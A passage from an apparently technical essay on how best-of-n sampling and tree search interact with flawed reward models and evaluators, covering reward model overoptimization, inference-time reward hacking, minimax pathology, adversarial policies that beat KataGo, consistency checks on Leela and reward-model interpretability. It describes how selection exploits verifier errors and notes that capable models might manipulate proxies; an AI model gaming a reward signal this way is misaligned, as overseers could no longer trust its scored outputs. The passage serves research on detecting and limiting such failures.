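To derive it, we replace each score by its rank u among all possible samples, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single sample is equally likely to have any rank, so the highest of n ranks is below u with probability u^n and has density n × u^(n−1). Since a single sample's rank has density 1, this is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an output at rank u. The average of log u for the highest rank is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the factor is log n − (n − 1)/n.

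The formula gives 3.2 nats for 64 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound on the divergence, though several earlier papers had treated it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability one half, choosing the best of many samples can move it by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. For long texts, where the same sample hardly ever appears twice, the formula is nearly exact.

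These small numbers are a poor measure of how much selection changes the probability of a rare output. The formula depends only on n, so it gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples whether the verifier ranks a flaw first or last. The divergence is an average in which rare outputs have little weight. If the verifier gives its top score to an output with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples raise that probability to about one in 1,000. This thousandfold increase accounts for only about 0.006 nats.

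However, best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely, because the system can return only what it has drawn. The bounds in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) approach the same limit. With 64 samples, an output with a probability of one in a billion stays below one in 15 million. That helps protect a system with few users, but a system that answers a billion requests could still return the output about 64 times.

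### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose 100 answers are equally good and a reward model scores each with a random error of standard deviation 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average, because it belongs to the answer with the largest upward error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

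Overestimation alone doesn't make selection harmful. If the answers differ in quality as much as the errors do, and both follow a normal distribution, half of the top answer's lead is real. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the top answer of 100 scores about 3.5 above average and is about 1.8 better. With 1,000 answers, the top one scores about 4.6 above average and is about 2.3 better, so quality still rises as the overestimate grows. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, concluded from a similar calculation that simple noise could not explain the declines they had measured.

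Quality falls only if the verifier's errors are worst among the highest-scoring answers. In an invented example, the verifier scores ordinary answers without error, and their quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one sample in 1,000 is a trap, with a quality of −3 and a higher score than any ordinary answer.

| Samples | Chance of returning the trap | Average true quality |
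| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.49 |
| 50 | 4.9% | 1.99 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.71 |

The verifier is wrong about only one answer in 1,000, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test. Until the number of samples reaches somewhere between 50 and 100, the gain from better ordinary answers outweighs the harm from the rare answers the verifier misjudges. With 1,000 samples, the system does worse than the generator alone.

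### The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring this effect with human judgements would have been very expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to choose among a language model's answers and scored the choices with the gold model.

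As the number of samples grew, the proxy's score for the chosen answer kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score fitted the formula

d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Quality is highest at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the divergence. So if quality peaked at 20 samples, the formula would predict that the whole gain was gone by about 10,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a test with up to 60,000.

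Larger proxies and more training data generally gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection, although its quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

The gold model was only a stand-in for human preferences, so the experiment did not measure any difference between its scores and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warned that more capable models might actively manipulate the proxy, which could break the pattern they had found.

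Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the study with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 samples per question, to measure how much the peak improves when the proxy is trained on more comparisons. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raised the peak only slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. Their theory gives a limit of the same form, under which raising the greatest possible gain by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million. The plain logarithm fitted the data nearly as well as its square root, so the exact form is uncertain, but both imply that adding more data of the same kind is a slow way to make heavy selection safe.

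### When does more sampling hurt?

Recent papers call the problem inference-time reward hacking, because it appears when the system runs, without any further training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that with an imperfect reward model, best-of-n can get worse once n passes a certain point. The paper also tests this with 8,192 samples per question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model. The table lists the reward models from smallest to largest and shows the change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini's ordinary answers, with and without the paper's remedy.

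| Reward model | School maths, best-of-n | School maths, remedy | Harder maths, best-of-n | Harder maths, remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

In these tests, best-of-n did worse than the generator alone only with the weakest reward model on school maths. With some other combinations of task, generator and reward model, accuracy kept improving as the number of samples grew. Huang and colleagues suggest that the generator's answers in those cases resembled the reward model's training data. Accuracy can therefore decline as samples are added, but it doesn't always, and a developer can't predict a decline from the number of samples alone.

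The damage can be much greater on unfamiliar tasks. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used OASST to choose among answers from a 3-billion-parameter language model. On school maths, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Khattar and colleagues studied a milder case by adding errors to the robot's simulator, such as noise in the predicted positions of objects. Averaged over all 60 tasks, using 75 candidates instead of one still reduced violations slightly, from 10.3% to 9.1%. But in some groups of tasks, more candidates led to more violations. In the hardest tasks near human hands, going from 30 to 75 candidates raised violations from 10% to 18% when the simulated arm responded too strongly. The researchers chose this group because it showed the effect clearly, and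 the 10% and 18% figures come from only 50 episodes each.

Their best evidence comes from replaying the same saved decisions with different numbers of candidates, while rejecting every movement the simulator predicted to be unsafe. The chosen movement was still unsafe in 95 decisions with five candidates, and in 161 with 75 candidates. No filter that relies on the same simulator can catch these errors, because the simulator rates the movements as safe.

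Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns. As selection gets stronger, true quality may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Their theorem that quality has at most one turning point, whatever the relation between score and quality, is too general. Suppose the only correct answers are those that score between the 50th and 60th percentiles and those in the top 0.1%. Best-of-n is then right 10.1% of the time with one sample, 11.2% with two, 1.4% with 12 and 63% with 1,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, as in Gao's experiments. But a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling.

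### Remedies

Most of the remedies limit how much a high score can raise an answer's chances. Huang and colleagues' method sets a score threshold, discards answers below it, and accepts the others with a probability that rises in proportion to how far they exceed it. This puts a fixed cap on how many times more likely any answer can become, whereas the cap for best-of-n is n, which grows with every sample. If the cap were 50, a flaw with a probability of 0.001 could never make up more than 5% of the answers, however many samples the system drew. In the table, the method gains slightly less than best-of-n in some cases where the reward model is good, though many of the differences are within the margin of error.

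Soft best-of-n is simpler. It picks each sample with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a single overrated answer doesn't always win. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a very large one gives ordinary best-of-n. In the robot tests, the best settings raised safe completion from about 48% to 52–53% for two of the three kinds of simulator error and hardly helped with the third. Khattar and colleagues tried four settings on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, so the best result is probably a slight overestimate, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

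Khalaf and colleagues choose λ or n by finding the point where true quality stops improving. This requires true scores for a sample of answers, from people or a much better judge. In one test, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5% of answers. With around 50 or more samples, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly revises one answer, as Karan and Du's sampler does, but uses the reward model's score to decide whether to keep each change. More computation brings the answers closer to a fixed balance between the generator's probabilities and the reward model's scores, instead of making the selection more extreme. Faria reports lower error rates than best-of-n across several benchmarks. But an answer with an extremely high score can still become far more likely, so a flaw like the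 trap in the earlier example could remain.

Yu and colleagues use a method they call caution, which lowers the scores of unusual answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on the generator's ordinary answers. If it predicts poorly on a new answer, that answer is probably unusual, so the system subtracts a penalty from its score. With this penalty, accuracy on school maths peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard it fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, which is much better than 1.7% but still a large drop. Using the reward model's score lowered accuracy on those tasks, since ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1% at 512 samples.

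This remedy can fail because good answers can be unusual too. For example, a preference for normal-looking moves gives the wrong result when the winning move is a sacrifice, as in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that part of the disagreement about best-of-n comes from how researchers measure success. It measures how often the chosen answer wins a direct comparison, which is closer to how developers train reward models. By this measure, some earlier remedies are suboptimal, but ordinary best-of-n is still open to reward hacking. The paper proposes a variant that provably removes reward hacking.

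### Forecasting rare outputs from small samples

All of these calculations need p, which is hard to measure when a flaw is too rare to appear in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate the risk from far fewer queries than a model will receive after release. Counting failures would be no use if there are none to count. Instead, they estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. Their method has four steps:

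1. Estimate this probability, p, for every test query, either from the probabilities the model gives to a specific harmful text or by sampling many answers.
2. Take the ten queries with the highest values and convert each to −log(−log p).
3. Fit a straight line that relates these values to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to estimate how high the worst probability will be among a much larger number of queries.

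The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For dangerous chemical and biological information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, their method underestimated the worst query's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test queries.

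These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have good reason to send different ones. The forecasts were also checked against at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set contained. Most of these checks measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which understates the risk if other wordings are just as harmful.

Jones and colleagues calculate the overall risk for a model that gives one answer per query. For a system that samples repeatedly, the forecast should be based on the number of samples rather than the number of requests. Suppose a flaw has a probability of one in 100 million per sample and the system receives a million requests. The chance that the flaw ever appears is 1% with one sample per request and 47% with 64. If the verifier ranks the flawed sample highest, a user will see it.

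Newer methods try to produce examples of the rare behaviour as well as estimate how often it happens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, drawing harmful answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weighting each one by how much less likely the original model is to write it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) searches for the prompts that lead to the most severe behaviour while tracking how common those prompts are. It found a tail of severe behaviour in every model tested. *PosteriorBench* (2026) is a benchmark for comparing methods that make rare behaviours appear more often.

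With examples like these, an inspector can also find out where the verifier ranks the flaw. Choosing the best of n samples multiplies the probability of a very rare flaw by about n × F^(n−1), where F is the fraction of ordinary answers that score below the flawed one. Suppose the generator produces a flaw once in 100,000 answers, as estimated by importance sampling, and 0.1% of its ordinary answers score higher. A system that draws 1,000 samples will return the flaw about once in 270 answers, or about 370 times as often as the generator alone. If 1% of ordinary answers score higher, the system will return the flaw less often than the generator alone.

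## Does deeper search repair a faulty evaluator?

Best-of-n scores each finished answer only once, so it can't correct a score that is too high. A tree search also scores what could come after each option, so it may correct some of the evaluator's mistakes. Its success depends largely on how similar those mistakes are across the positions it examines.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

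Suppose an evaluator scores positions from −1 to +1, with a random error of typical size 0.2. If the errors are independent, the average of n scores has a typical error of

0.2 / √n

which comes to 0.01 for 400 positions. Now suppose the evaluator also overrates all 400 positions by 0.1. The average is still 0.1 too high, and would be after 400 million positions.

Most real errors are partly shared between positions. If each score has a typical error of 0.2 and the errors of any two positions have a correlation of 0.1, the average of 400 scores has a typical error of about 0.064, about the same as the average of ten independent scores. The argument that averaging makes AlphaZero's search tolerant of network errors therefore applies only to the part of each error that varies between positions.

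A bias in the evaluator does harm when it favours one move over another. If it raises every score equally, the order of the moves stays the same. Suppose move A is worth 0.05 and move B is worth 0.10, but the evaluator overrates every position after A by 0.1. If the engine scores one position after each move, random error leads it to pick B, the right move, about 43% of the time. If it averages 400 positions after each move, the random error mostly cancels but the bias remains, so it picks B only about once in 5,000 tries.

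A deeper search can still overcome a bias like this if it reaches positions the bias doesn't affect. Checkmate has an exact value, and an evaluator that scores a sacrifice wrongly may score the position three moves later correctly.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Minimax keeps the highest or lowest score instead of averaging, so independent errors can grow on the way up the tree. Suppose a player has five moves, all losing, and the evaluator independently mistakes each loss for a win 10% of the time. The chance that at least one move looks like a win is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, so one level of search has roughly quadrupled the error rate. If the evaluator were always wrong about all five moves or none of them, the rate would stay at 10%, and averaging couldn't remove these shared errors.

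Around 1980, Dana Nau and D. F. Beal found that this effect can make deeper search harmful, which is now called minimax pathology. Nau (1980) described an infinite class of game trees in which searching deeper makes decisions more and more random. *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* (Nau, 1983) then compared two invented games. In both, the players take turns cutting a board into equal strips and keeping one, until a single square is left and decides the winner. The winning squares are scattered at random in the first game, while in the second, squares reached by similar moves tend to have the same winner. The evaluator measures the share of winning squares left on the board.

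The table shows how often minimax chose a winning move over a losing one, with five options per turn and seven turns left. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Search depth | Random squares | Similar neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

In the game with random squares, each extra level of search made the choice worse until the search came within one move of the end, where the evaluator makes no mistakes. But deeper search helped in this game too when there were only two options per turn. Nau also proved that, under certain conditions, a deep enough search in a tree with enough options gives every move the same top score, so the engine has to choose at random.

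Chess has plenty of options per turn, so something else must protect it. Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- Neighbouring positions are similar. One move usually changes only a little of the board, so a position that is clearly winning has mostly good positions around it.
- Games can end early. Judea Pearl, as Nau reports, showed that in one class of games the evaluator's error had to fall by more than half with each level to avoid pathology. Adding endings at random throughout the tree removed the problem.
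- Deeper positions are often easier to judge. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, points out that positions close to an undecided one are also nearly undecided, while later ones can be clearly won or lost. An evaluator with the same numerical error then mistakes fewer wins for losses.
- Evaluators use many different scores. Luštrek found that pathology returns when there are too few possible values, because repeated maxima and minima soon leave only two of them.

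The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) says that pathology is infrequent in practice, but it does occur. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010) that looking further ahead sometimes hurt in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah and a sliding-tile puzzle. A chess engine can therefore gain hundreds of Elo from search and still play some positions worse because of it.

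### Too much averaging

Monte-Carlo tree search, which averages evaluations, can also choose worse moves when it searches more. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, invented games in which they could set what proportion of the alternatives to a winning move would give up the win. When all the alternatives gave up the win, larger searches chose worse moves than small ones for every evaluator and setting in their main experiments. The effect almost disappeared when only half did.

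They also proved that this can happen with a perfect evaluator, if the search spreads its visits too evenly. Suppose every position has ten moves, and a winning player to move has exactly one that keeps the win. If White plays the right move, White is still winning after all ten of Black's replies. If White blunders, Black is winning, but nine of Black's ten replies give the win back to White. After one more move by each side, White is winning in 91.0% of the positions that follow the right move and 90.9% of those that follow the blunder. An even average over those positions is therefore almost the same for both moves, although every score in it is correct.

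Nguyen and Ramanujan also used deep Stockfish searches to estimate how unforgiving chess is. In roughly 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives changed the outcome. This doesn't mean that Leela plays those positions worse with more search. The paper's invented games are equally unforgiving at every turn and rarely end within the search's reach, and the search used on them has no learned policy. Leela's policy directs most visits to plausible moves, which probably prevents much of the uneven averaging that makes deeper search play worse, as long as the policy includes the reply that matters.

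### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

The best evidence of a fault that survives enormous amounts of search comes from Go. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a policy and value network with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could run KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

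The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by steering towards an unusual type of position in which KataGo's network misjudges whether a large group of its own stones is safe.

| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. With about 2,400 times as many, it still lost most of its games, and each move would take over an hour on a high-end home computer. The last two win rates could be off by more than ten percentage points because they come from so few games, but deeper search clearly did not remove the fault.

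KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and often changed its estimate only one move before losing the group. A shared error would produce this pattern, because if the network wrongly evaluates the group as safe in nearly every position the search reaches, the average will also be wrong until the search finds the capture itself. In Leela's forgotten puzzles, by contrast, the value output was usually right one move later, which is why Sandmann and colleagues found that a small search was nearly always enough.

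Other weaknesses in KataGo were easier to repair. Wang and colleagues' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to end the game too early. The attack worked only against very small searches, and a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it completely. A later attacker exploited a different blind spot and won 91% of its games at 512 visits, but did much worse against larger searches. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research, KataGo's developer said this blind spot was only two or three moves deep, so search could get past it more easily. He attributed the more persistent weakness to training, because the positions involved are rare when KataGo plays itself and take so many forms that the network sees too few examples to learn them well.

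### How the defences fared

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against several defended versions of KataGo and a new Go program built on a transformer. The table starts with the newest network and ends with an earlier result from Wang and colleagues.

| Defended program | Attacker's win rate with less search | With more search |
| --- | --- | --- |
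| KataGo, May 2024, trained on known attacks | | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on known attacks | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence, against the last round's attacker | | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |
| Transformer instead of KataGo's usual network | | 78% at 65,536 visits |
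| KataGo, May 2023, trained on known attacks | 47% at 4,096 visits | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, by FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work. The win rates are not a fair ranking of the defences, because some attackers had more training than others.

Defending against one fixed attacker was fairly easy, and the December 2023 network never lost to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker could usually find another form of the same weakness, often with a small fraction of the computation used to train the defended program. Human players can easily handle all of the new forms. The transformer result also makes it unlikely that the weakness comes from KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small local patches. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that only plays against itself may never have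 to learn about such positions.

The defences made deeper search more effective against some attacks. One attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the program searched eight times as much. Another attacker still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so someone who tested only the first might have wrongly concluded that 4,096 visits made the program safe.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026), a study of Connect Four and the simpler game Chomp, distinguishes superhuman play, defined by results against strong opponents, from perfect play, defined as choosing an optimal move in every legal position. KataGo's win rate against ordinary opponents shows only superhuman play, because those opponents seldom reach the positions KataGo gets wrong.

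### Positions that should have the same score

Nobody can check most of a superhuman engine's scores directly, but some pairs of positions must have equal values. Swapping White and Black and mirroring the board, for example, should leave the evaluation unchanged for the player to move. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr used pairs like these to find errors in Leela without knowing the right scores (*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, 2023).

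One test compares Leela's evaluation of a position with its evaluation after its own recommended move. The two should nearly match, since the first already assumes best play. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but the estimate dropped to 0% after its recommended move. Across 400,000 positions, large disagreements were rare and became rarer with more search. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount on the scale from −1 to +1.

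| Nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 53.9% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| 1,600 | 10.5% | 0.06% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% |

Searching the first hundred nodes removed most of the large disagreements. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

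Some of this improvement may not mean that the scores are more accurate. In a larger search, most visits go through the recommended move, so the two evaluations increasingly rely on the same later positions and would agree more even if the scores of those positions were wrong. An engine that scored every position as 0 would pass all of these tests. The tests could also miss a fault like KataGo's if the network misjudged both positions in the same way. They are good at finding errors that vary between equivalent positions, which are also the errors that search removes most easily.

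Fluri and colleagues also used Stockfish to try to separate the effect of search from that of the evaluator. They compared the version with a neural evaluator, searching 81,000 nodes, to the version with the old hand-written evaluator, which needed about 4.1 million nodes to play equally well. On the recommended-move test, the neural version had a difference above 0.25 in 5.1% of positions and the hand-written version in 1.6%. When they cut the hand-written version's search to 81,000 nodes, its rate rose to 4.4%, so the extra search seems to explain most of its advantage on this test.

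A chess player objected online that Leela might not be superhuman at the small search budgets tested, and that a search of about 12,000 nodes, which takes a few seconds, found the winning move in both versions of one published example. One of the researchers cited Meloni's estimate that Leela plays at about 3,000 Elo with only 100 nodes. The critic then accepted that Leela is almost certainly superhuman at hundreds of nodes, though probably not at one. That seems right for the budgets in the main tests, but the critic's example is still a good reason not to assume that an inconsistency at 400 nodes will affect an engine that searches for several seconds per move.

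An engine can also look more consistent on random positions than on positions chosen to expose its faults. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly modified positions to increase the disagreement between the engine's evaluations of a board and its rotated copy. They found up to nine times as many failures this way as with random positions, even when the engine searched 1,600 nodes.

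### Tree search with a learned verifier

For language models, Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found a case where the advantage of search reverses as the budget grows. They used beam search, which builds several solutions in parallel:

1. The generator writes several possible next steps for each partial solution.
2. A learned verifier scores all the resulting partial solutions.
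3. The system keeps the highest-scoring ones and discards the rest.
4. It repeats this until the remaining solutions are complete.

The researchers compared this with independently sampling the same number of complete solutions. A problem counted as solved if any solution was correct. The table shows the difference search made for DeepSeekMath, a 7-billion-parameter model. The search used a verifier that estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from each partial solution.

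| Maths problems | One solution | 32 solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest level | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Middle level | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Hardest level | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Hardest level, left out of training | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

The same reversal appeared with a second type of verifier, which judges whether each step is correct, with a second model, and on an easier set of problems. The result is more striking because search had the larger budget. It generated eight candidates at each step for every partial solution it kept.

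To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed discarded partial solutions several times to see whether any led to the right answer. In 77–89% of failed searches, the generator had produced a usable partial solution at every step, but at some step the verifier had discarded all the usable ones. Generating more candidates for the verifier to choose from often didn't help and sometimes made results worse.

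Repeated sampling can overtake a search guided by a faulty verifier. Suppose the verifier guides the search to a correct solution on 60% of problems and always discards the right approach on the other 40%. Search then solves 60% however many solutions it keeps. If each independent sample has a 5% chance of being correct, sampling finds a correct solution to 5% of problems with one sample, 56% with 16 and 81% with 32. Sampling improves because each sample is a new chance to succeed, whereas a larger search repeats the verifier's errors.

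This doesn't mean plain sampling gives users better answers. Without an exact checker, the system would need a verifier to pick one of the 32 solutions, and the same verifier might reject the correct one at that stage too. Search did better in the one-solution test, which required no choice between solutions.

The models are also small and old by current standards. A better verifier could move the crossing point to a much larger budget or remove it. Yu and colleagues tried two simple ways of relying less on the verifier, and both helped.

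### Conditions for repair

Search tends to correct a fault when the evaluator's errors vary between the positions that the search combines. It also tends to do so when it can reach positions where the evaluator is right or the rules give an exact result, provided it doesn't discard the right option before reaching them.

Deeper search tends not to repair a fault when the evaluator makes the same error throughout the part of the tree that the search can reach. More search makes the result worse if it removes noise that was hiding a bias, selects the largest of many independent errors, or gives a bad verifier more chances to reject a good option. The harm may appear only after an initial improvement, as can happen when best-of-n sampling uses a proxy reward model.

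Whether deeper search repairs a faulty evaluator depends on the search budget as well as the evaluator. If the evaluator misses a consequence three moves away, a search that looks ten moves ahead can correct the error, but one that looks only two moves ahead can't. An inspector needs to test the system at the search budget it will use and include positions chosen to exploit the fault.

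## How can the whole system be interpreted?

A language model with the same weights shows three different levels of ability when it has to answer a long sum at once, can reason step by step, or has a calculator. Supporters of system-level inspection conclude that the whole arrangement needs explaining, because nobody ever uses the weights alone. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for systems in which language models plan, call tools and pass work to each other. If such a system fails, an investigator might have a map of the pixels that mattered to the vision model, attention weights from the language model and a log of tool calls, but these explanations are in different units and there is no obvious way to combine them. The failure may also appear long after the original error. A misread image at step 1 might restrict the plan at step 3, lead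 to the wrong tool at step 5 and cause a visible failure only at step 8.

The opposing view is that the whole system needs no separate study, because everything it learned is in its weights and anyone can read the search code. Someone who understood both should be able to work out what they do together.

A system's weights, code, stored memory and random seeds together determine its output. Watching from outside can't explain why a network scored a position at +3. But working out what the parts do together can take as much computation as running them, because a short search program may call the network millions of times, and each score affects which position it looks at next. Sandmann and colleagues had Leela's network, its search code and a causal account of the network's late layers, but they still had to run the search to learn which puzzles the engine would solve.

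Zhu and colleagues describe the problem well but report no experiments. They argue that a system failure can't be explained by adding up explanations of its components. That is correct, but following the components as they interact might still explain it. They also reject Shapley values for these systems because a pipeline without its perception module does nothing. This objection is weaker for chess engines and best-of-n systems, where each part has a usable substitute, although how credit is split still depends on which substitute is used.

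### Recording the search

Few deployed systems keep detailed logs of their intermediate states, according to Zhu and colleagues, so the first step is often to start recording them. For an engine like Leela, the log would contain the path of each visit, the network's policy and value for the new position, and the running totals for each possible move. The inspector then looks for the point where the engine's top move changed and the evaluations that caused the change.

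In the example of moves A and B, A loses its lead on the second visit, when the network evaluates the position after Black takes the queen. The record therefore identifies one position and two network outputs worth studying: the probability of the queen capture and the value after it. Researchers can then start probing or patching from the input that decided the move.

Stockfish examines too many positions to save them all. A method that needs less storage is to save its preferred move at each depth and rerun the search around the depth where the move changed. The rerun has to start with the same stored memory.

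Best-of-16 requires recording only the prompt, the 16 answers, their scores and the random seeds. The runner-up is particularly informative because if it is nearly identical to the winner, the selection hardly mattered.

A log shows the order of events but not what caused what. For a system that works in steps, the inspector should also save the system's state before each step, so that they can change one step and rerun the rest. In the example of the misread image, correcting the reading at step 1 would show whether the misreading caused the failure at step 8.

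### Plotting behaviour against the search budget

A test at one search budget can't show whether search is removing a fault or spreading it. Plotting how often the fault appears at several budgets gives a better idea of the cause.

| As the budget grows, the fault becomes | Likely explanation | Earlier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much rarer | Search reaches positions that the evaluator judges correctly | Leela's forgotten puzzles |
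| Only slightly rarer | The evaluator makes the same error nearly everywhere the search looks | KataGo's misjudged groups |
| More common | The verifier ranks the flawed output first | The overrated "trap" answer |
| More common, then rarer | The flaw ranks high, but not highest | A flaw that 1% of samples outscore |

For best-of-n, the whole curve can come from one pool of N scored samples. If the system picks n of them at random, the sample ranked r-th from the top is the best of those n with probability

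C(N − r, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a pool of 64 contains one flawed answer, ranked second. Best-of-n returns it 1.6% of the time with one sample, 19% with 16 and 25% with 32, but never with all 64. The inspector gets this curve without drawing any more samples, though one pool on one task is weak evidence about others.

### Swapping one part

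A budget curve suggests which part is at fault, and an inspector can test this directly by replacing that part and keeping the rest fixed. With two generators and two verifiers, the inspector can run all four combinations. If the fault appears with one generator regardless of the verifier, that generator is probably the source. If it appears in only one combination, neither part causes it alone.

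Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, swapped the base model to study how reward models get their values. Developers usually build a reward model by further training an existing language model, the base model, on people's preferences. The researchers trained reward models from two families of base model, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with identical preference data and training settings. The Llama versions gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma versions to words about relationships, such as "love". The same difference appeared in ten leading public reward models and in the base models' own word probabilities. It was also surprisingly durable as the amount of preference data grew.

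Someone who inspected only the preference data would have missed this. The swap shows that the base model matters, but it doesn't show which part of the model's original training produced the difference.

Swapping out one part can mislead when the parts were designed for each other. For example, Stockfish's network would look much worse in an engine without quiescence search. The search limit also needs to be chosen carefully, because a slower replacement may win at equal nodes but lose at equal time.

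### Looking inside the verifier

Most interpretability research has studied generators, but in a best-of-n system the verifier selects the final output. Reward models are in some ways easier to study because they output a single number.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions about values. The models differed substantially, even though their developers had trained them for similar purposes, and they overrated common words. This method would miss any bias that appears only in longer answers.

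Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted tools such as the logit lens to reward models. The final score is a weighted sum of the last activations, which are themselves the sum of what each component of the network added. The score therefore splits into one contribution per component:

score = b + w·a₀ + w·a₁ + w·a₂ + …

Here w is the fixed set of output weights, b is a constant, a₀ is the input's representation and each later a is what one component added. Nadaf used activation patching to test whether the components with the largest contributions were the ones that mattered most, on about 695 pairs of answers for each of two reward models. If they were, the ranking by contribution and the ranking by patching effect would have a correlation near 1, but the correlations were −0.26 and −0.03. Nadaf suggests that when one component changes, others can compensate, so an exact breakdown of the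 score can still be a poor guide to what would change it.

Interventions have produced more useful information. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five reward models for biases. Starting a correct answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" reduced the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer by 22.6% on average. Some newer models also preferred short wrong answers to long correct ones, apparently because their developers had overcorrected an earlier preference for long answers.

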